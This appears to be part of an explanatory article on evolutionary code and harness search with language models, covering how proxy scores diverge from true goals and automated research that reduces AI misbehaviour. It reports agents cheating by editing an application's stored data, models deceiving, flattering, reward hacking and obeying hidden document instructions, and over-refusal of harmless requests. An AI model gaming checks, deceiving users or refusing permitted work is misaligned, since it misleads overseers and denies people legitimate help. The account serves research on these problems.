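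Uniform blind sampling is therefore too weak a baseline for these searches. A fairer baseline is many independent attempts by the same model. Suppose one independent attempt in 1,000 succeeds, compared with one in 250 during an evolutionary search. The search then adds log₂ 4, or 2 bits, however rarely random text would succeed. This baseline separates the model's existing ability from the value of the score, as coin-toss rewards do in reinforcement learning. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Gideoni, Risi and Gal in which simple baselines matched elaborate evolutionary systems.

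A few evaluators check the intended property completely, so their results need no held-out test. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's 1969 algorithm needs. *Janus* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a computer can verify the procedure exactly in less than a millisecond.

### New algorithms or better constants

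Pelleriti and colleagues recorded 121 runs of four evolutionary systems that used five language models. Six of the tasks were to produce mathematical constructions, such as circle packings, and ten came from programming contests. Each run had 100 rounds, and a language model labelled every edit by type.

Tuning numerical constants was the most common kind of edit, but rarer kinds were more likely to help. Replacing a core part of the algorithm raised the odds of a better score by a factor of 1.55. Adding or removing an external library raised them by a factor of 3.58, though this estimate is based on only 104 edits.

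In the median run, about 30 per cent of the lines the search added restored something deleted earlier in the same lineage. Pelleriti and colleagues describe the restored lines as identical to the deleted ones, but according to their appendix, the figure also includes changes to comments and spacing, and lines that differ only in their numbers, so some of the repetition is ordinary tuning.

To test how much tuning alone could achieve, they adjusted only the constants in 36 programs taken from the middle of runs. They used Bayesian optimisation, which chooses each new setting by fitting a statistical model to the scores so far. With 24 evaluations per program, this improved 22 of the 36. Of 15 tuned programs compared with the best program from the whole run, 13 did at least as well. In one geometry problem, 100 rounds of evolution had reached a score of 0.521, while tuning an intermediate program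 reached 0.886. On these mathematical tasks a better constant is a real improvement, since the score measures the construction itself, but a method using less computation could have found it. The evolutionary search still had to produce the program that the tuning started from.

In another experiment, Pelleriti and colleagues reran the exact prompts behind 36 breakthroughs, ten times each. The model almost never wrote the same program again, but the new programs reached a median of 76 per cent of the original score. They conclude that the gains are broadly reproducible. The ratio does not establish this, because a breakthrough's parent program may already have had, say, 90 per cent of the breakthrough's score, and a repeat at 76 per cent would then be worse than the parent.

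The contest problems allow a direct check for overfitting because the organiser, AtCoder, judges programs on private tests. Of 30 runs that Pelleriti and colleagues rescored on those tests, nine improved on both the public and private tests, nine improved on the public tests but got worse on the private ones, and twelve showed no private change. Six of the nine losses were at most 200 rating points, but the largest was 1,995. On one problem, the systems OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve both raised their public scores, but OpenEvolve gained 1,606 points on the private tests and ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610.

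### A perfect search score and three more solved tasks

In *DarwinX*, Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2026) evolved the software around a language model and left the model unchanged. This software, called a *harness*, includes the model's instructions, its tools and the rules for using them. A new version must raise the total success rate across tasks without losing more than a set amount on the tasks where it gets worse. For example, a version that gains 0.6 on one task and loses 0.2 on another passes if the limit is 0.2 or more. It must then pass further tests before the search builds on it.

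One experiment used TerminalWorld, a collection of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. Zhang and colleagues used 94 tasks for the search and kept 41 others for testing. The search score rose about 50 points, from 0.505 to 1.000, while success on the held-out tasks rose 7 points, from 61.0 to 68.3 per cent (25 tasks to 28). The two gains are not strictly comparable, because the search score came from a changing subset of the training tasks.

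Even the gain of 7 points is uncertain. If the evolved harness solved three extra tasks and lost none, two equally good harnesses would still differ that clearly by chance, in either direction, a quarter of the time. The evolved harness also solved three more tasks with a second language model, but in that test the original version lost three tasks to technical errors and the evolved version lost only one.

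Selecting the best of many noisy scores can by itself produce a large gap between the winner's score and its true success rate. Suppose 100 harnesses all have a true success rate of 60 per cent, and the search scores each on its own random sample of 20 tasks. Chance alone gives the scores a standard deviation of 11 points, so by the best-of-n formula the winner scores about 27 points too high. With 2,000 tasks each, the error would be less than 3 points. Repeated testing on the same 20 tasks reduces the noise within each task, but it does not measure how a harness would do on other tasks.

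Zhang and colleagues credit the held-out gain to keeping and merging diverse versions. Four specialised versions solved 24, 25, 26 and 27 of the held-out tasks, and the merged harness solved 28. These differences are too small to show whether that explanation is right. In a second experiment, on web browsing, the held-out gain was much larger even though the search rejected every merged version.

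In that experiment, the search used 300 invented requests judged by a language model, and the test used 1,260 real tasks with exact automatic checks. Success on the real tasks rose from 43.5 to 93.0 per cent, with attempts counted as failures if the agent cheated, for example by altering an application's stored data directly. Scores on the invented requests had risen less, from 19.7 per cent for the original to 38.4 and 34.4 per cent for two intermediate versions. But the original was a coding agent that had only just gained access to a browser, and an existing browser harness already reached 86.1 per cent with the same model. The search could therefore improve the agent a great deal by adding general browsing skills, which help with almost any request.

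### New cases from the same source

Peng and colleagues let the language model run its own experiments before submitting a program for scoring. In one task, the program packs items into bins as they arrive and is scored on how many more bins it uses than a theoretical minimum. The model has the rule that generates the items, but not the 100 sequences that the evaluator uses. In one run, it generated 400 sequences and found that gaps too small for any item caused 58 per cent of the wasted space. It then wrote a packing rule that took this into account, and its first submission cut the excess on the hidden sequences from 6.6 to 5.4 per cent.

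The table shows how far the final programs reduced the excess compared with the starting rule, averaged over five runs:

| Language model | Reduction on the evaluator's sequences | Reduction on 20 unseen sequences |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 3.1 points | 2.9 points |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 2.1 points | 1.7 points |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 2.9 points | 2.7 points |

Roughly 80 to 95 per cent of the gain carried over to data the search never saw. Results were similar for a second task, scheduling jobs on machines. The final programs cut delays by about half compared with the starting rule, and on new job arrivals their improvement of about 0.8 shrank by at most 0.021.

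The model's experiments improved the programs, but they do not explain why the gains carried over to unseen cases, because programs from runs without experiments also did about as well on those cases as on the evaluator's. A better explanation is that the unseen cases followed the same distribution as the evaluator's, and each run chose among only about 90 programs, scored on many cases. Peng and colleagues did not test the packing rules on items of other sizes, where a rule designed around particular gaps might do badly.

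Results on scientific equations show another limit of held-out tests. AgenticEvolve found equations that accurately predicted the test data on all twelve problems, including data outside the training range, but one equation had the wrong structure. Two of its input variables varied together in every data set, including the test data, so no accuracy test on those data could have separated their effects.

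### New workloads and unmeasured costs

In *AICHILLES*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for cases where evolved programs do worse than the human-written originals. They examined 30 programs that three evolutionary systems had produced for five computing tasks. Their tool runs both versions on the same valid workload and compares the results. Separate AI agents search for workloads that cause crashes, slow running, high memory use or worse solutions.

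Of the 49 distinct weaknesses they found, 25 were slower running, 11 were higher memory use, 7 were crashes or invalid results, and only 6 were worse solutions. One of the tasks, Prism, assigns language models to graphics processors so that no processor is overloaded. The evaluator scored how well the load was balanced but not how long the program took to balance it. The original program had 45 lines and placed each model with one pass over the processors. An evolutionary system called Engram turned it into 456 lines that try many arrangements and repeatedly swap models between processors. The version evolved by OpenEvolve had only 66 lines, but for each processor it considered, it checked all the others. With 100 processors, that takes roughly 100 times as many steps as the original. A scheduler that takes too long may still be using an old arrangement after demand has changed.

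In Prism, as in the model of happiness and beauty, the proxy leaves out a feature, in this case running time, and the search traded speed for a better score. More test workloads would not have prevented this unless the score also included time. Overfitting to the workloads is a separate problem. For example, OpenEvolve's version gave priority to large models, which suited the benchmark but could go wrong when many small models were in heavy demand.

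Zhou and colleagues searched for bad cases, so their count doesn't measure how often evolved programs fail in ordinary use, or whether they are worse on average. They also did not look for workloads on which the original programs fail and the evolved ones do well. Peng and colleagues measured average performance on typical new cases, so both sets of results could hold for the same program.

Asking the language model for robust code had not been enough to prevent the weaknesses. When Zhou and colleagues fed them back into the evolutionary loop and penalised programs that had them, the final programs avoided the problems. However, the improvements in benchmark score shrank, and some of the best robust programs were close to the human originals.

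### Updating the evaluator as the search moves

Some evaluations take hours or days, so designers train a fast proxy on a few real results and use it to guide the search. Liu and colleagues show how this can fail, using green fluorescent protein, whose variants biologists have measured in large numbers. They trained a proxy on sequences close to the natural one. As the search moved away from those sequences, the proxy's scores rose to about 5.6 while measured fluorescence fell to about 2.9.

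Their remedy, Janus, changes the evaluator during the search:

1. A language model writes several proxy evaluators as short programs, using what it knows about the science. Janus adjusts their constants to fit the real results so far.
2. The language model also writes new candidates. The proxies with the best record on similar candidates score each one.
3. Janus sends candidates for real evaluation if they look promising, uncertain or unusual. Now and then it sends one without consulting the proxies, in case they all share a mistake.
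4. Only candidates with a valid real result can become parents or the final answer.
5. Each real result changes how much weight the proxies behind that choice receive. Janus regularly refits the proxies, and the language model writes new ones.

Step 4 limits the damage from a bad proxy. In the protein search, an overrated sequence could lead to more overrated sequences, whereas in Janus an overrated candidate wastes one evaluation.

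Liu and colleagues compared Janus with a search that sends every candidate for real evaluation. The table gives the number of real evaluations each needed to reach 99 per cent of that search's final improvement:

| Task | Without proxies | Janus |
|---|---|---|
| Fast battery charging | 82 | 32 |
| Network traffic control | 222 | 100 |
| Separating wavelengths of light | 48 | 40 |
| Chemical reactor control | 15 | 3 |
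| Deliveries of perishable goods | 29 | 5 |

The average saving was 59.1 per cent. Janus also reached a better final result on all five tasks, averaged over three runs each. On three tasks, Liu and colleagues had an original and an evolved evaluator rank 40 later candidates, and scored how well each identified the top three, with 1 as a perfect score. The evolved evaluators scored higher on all three tasks, with increases from 0.69 to 0.97, from 0 to 0.69 and from 0.61 to 0.92.

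Without new evaluators, the final improvement was 13 per cent smaller on the network task and 34 per cent smaller on the light task. Liu and colleagues normally choose evaluators mainly for how well they identify the best candidates. When they used rank correlation across all candidates instead, the improvement was 3 per cent smaller on the network task and 38 per cent smaller on the light task.

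A poor proxy can be worse than none, even when the search also checks programs against the real objective. A search using a conventional statistical proxy, which assumed that programs with similar code perform similarly, did worse than the search without proxies on four of the five tasks.

Liu and colleagues did not run Janus on the protein problem, so they have not shown that it would have prevented the failure they started from. In the five tasks, the "real" evaluator was also a simulation. Janus keeps its proxies close to that simulation but does not correct the simulation if it differs from an actual battery or reactor.

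### AI agents that search for better safety training

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), an Anthropic study, applied this kind of search to training language models. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, flattery and obeying instructions hidden in a document. Five agents worked on each behaviour and shared their results. For up to 48 hours, each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes, received the model's scores and tried again.

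The score combined three to five public benchmarks for each behaviour. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

They combined these shares with a geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. A method that achieves 80 per cent on two benchmarks and nothing on a third scores zero, so agents could not succeed by focusing only on the easiest benchmark. The agents never saw the test questions.

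The best methods achieved between 26 per cent (for flattery) and 96 per cent (for reward hacking) of the possible improvement on the benchmarks they optimised. On the held-out benchmark for each of the ten behaviours, the top method beat the untrained model. Some held-out benchmarks were closer to the optimised ones than others. The power-seeking test used new games from a benchmark that the agents had already optimised, while the hidden-instructions test put the model in a new setting where it uses tools.

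A further test used Petri, a tool with which one AI model holds conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour in another. A judge then rates the worst behaviour from 1 to 10, with 1 the safest. Chen and colleagues give exact audit scores for two behaviours, which allow a comparison with the optimised benchmarks:

| Behaviour | Best result on the optimised benchmarks | Audit score before and after training | Share of possible audit improvement |
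|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 82% | 7.5 → 5.7 | about 28% |
| Obeying hidden instructions | 79% | 8.7 → 2.1 | about 86% |

Transfer thus varied greatly between two behaviours with similar benchmark scores. Most of the audit gain also came early. For hidden instructions, a method from the middle of the rankings lowered the audit score by 6.2 points, compared with 6.6 for the selected method. For deception, the mid-ranked method did as well as the selected one, and a method near the bottom of the rankings made the model worse in the audit, although it had slightly improved every benchmark.

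Optimising several benchmarks at once seems to have mattered a great deal, which fits Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's argument for training on many proxies. When a team of agents optimised only one benchmark for hidden instructions, its best method achieved 70.9 per cent of the possible improvement on that benchmark, but 2.0 per cent on one unseen benchmark and −11.9 per cent on another. Similarly, three teams each optimised a single benchmark for harmful requests, and their winning methods changed the average score on unseen benchmarks by no more than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

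A model that refuses everything also scores well on a benchmark of harmful requests. Chen and colleagues therefore rejected methods that made models refuse too many harmless requests. On one of the three benchmarks, the rejected methods averaged 80.1 per cent of the possible improvement, compared with 28.6 per cent for the accepted ones, so a designer without this check would have chosen a much less helpful model.

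The checks also allowed losses in the ability to follow detailed instructions, which fell for all ten selected methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The check rejected a method only if its drop was clearly larger than sampling error, which with 200 test questions meant a drop of roughly 11 to 13 points.

In a separate experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 searched for training data to improve an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the best resulting model scored 65 per cent on a Petri audit of all ten behaviours, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. The search had directly optimised the score on that audit, so the score does not show how much of the improvement would carry over to other tests.
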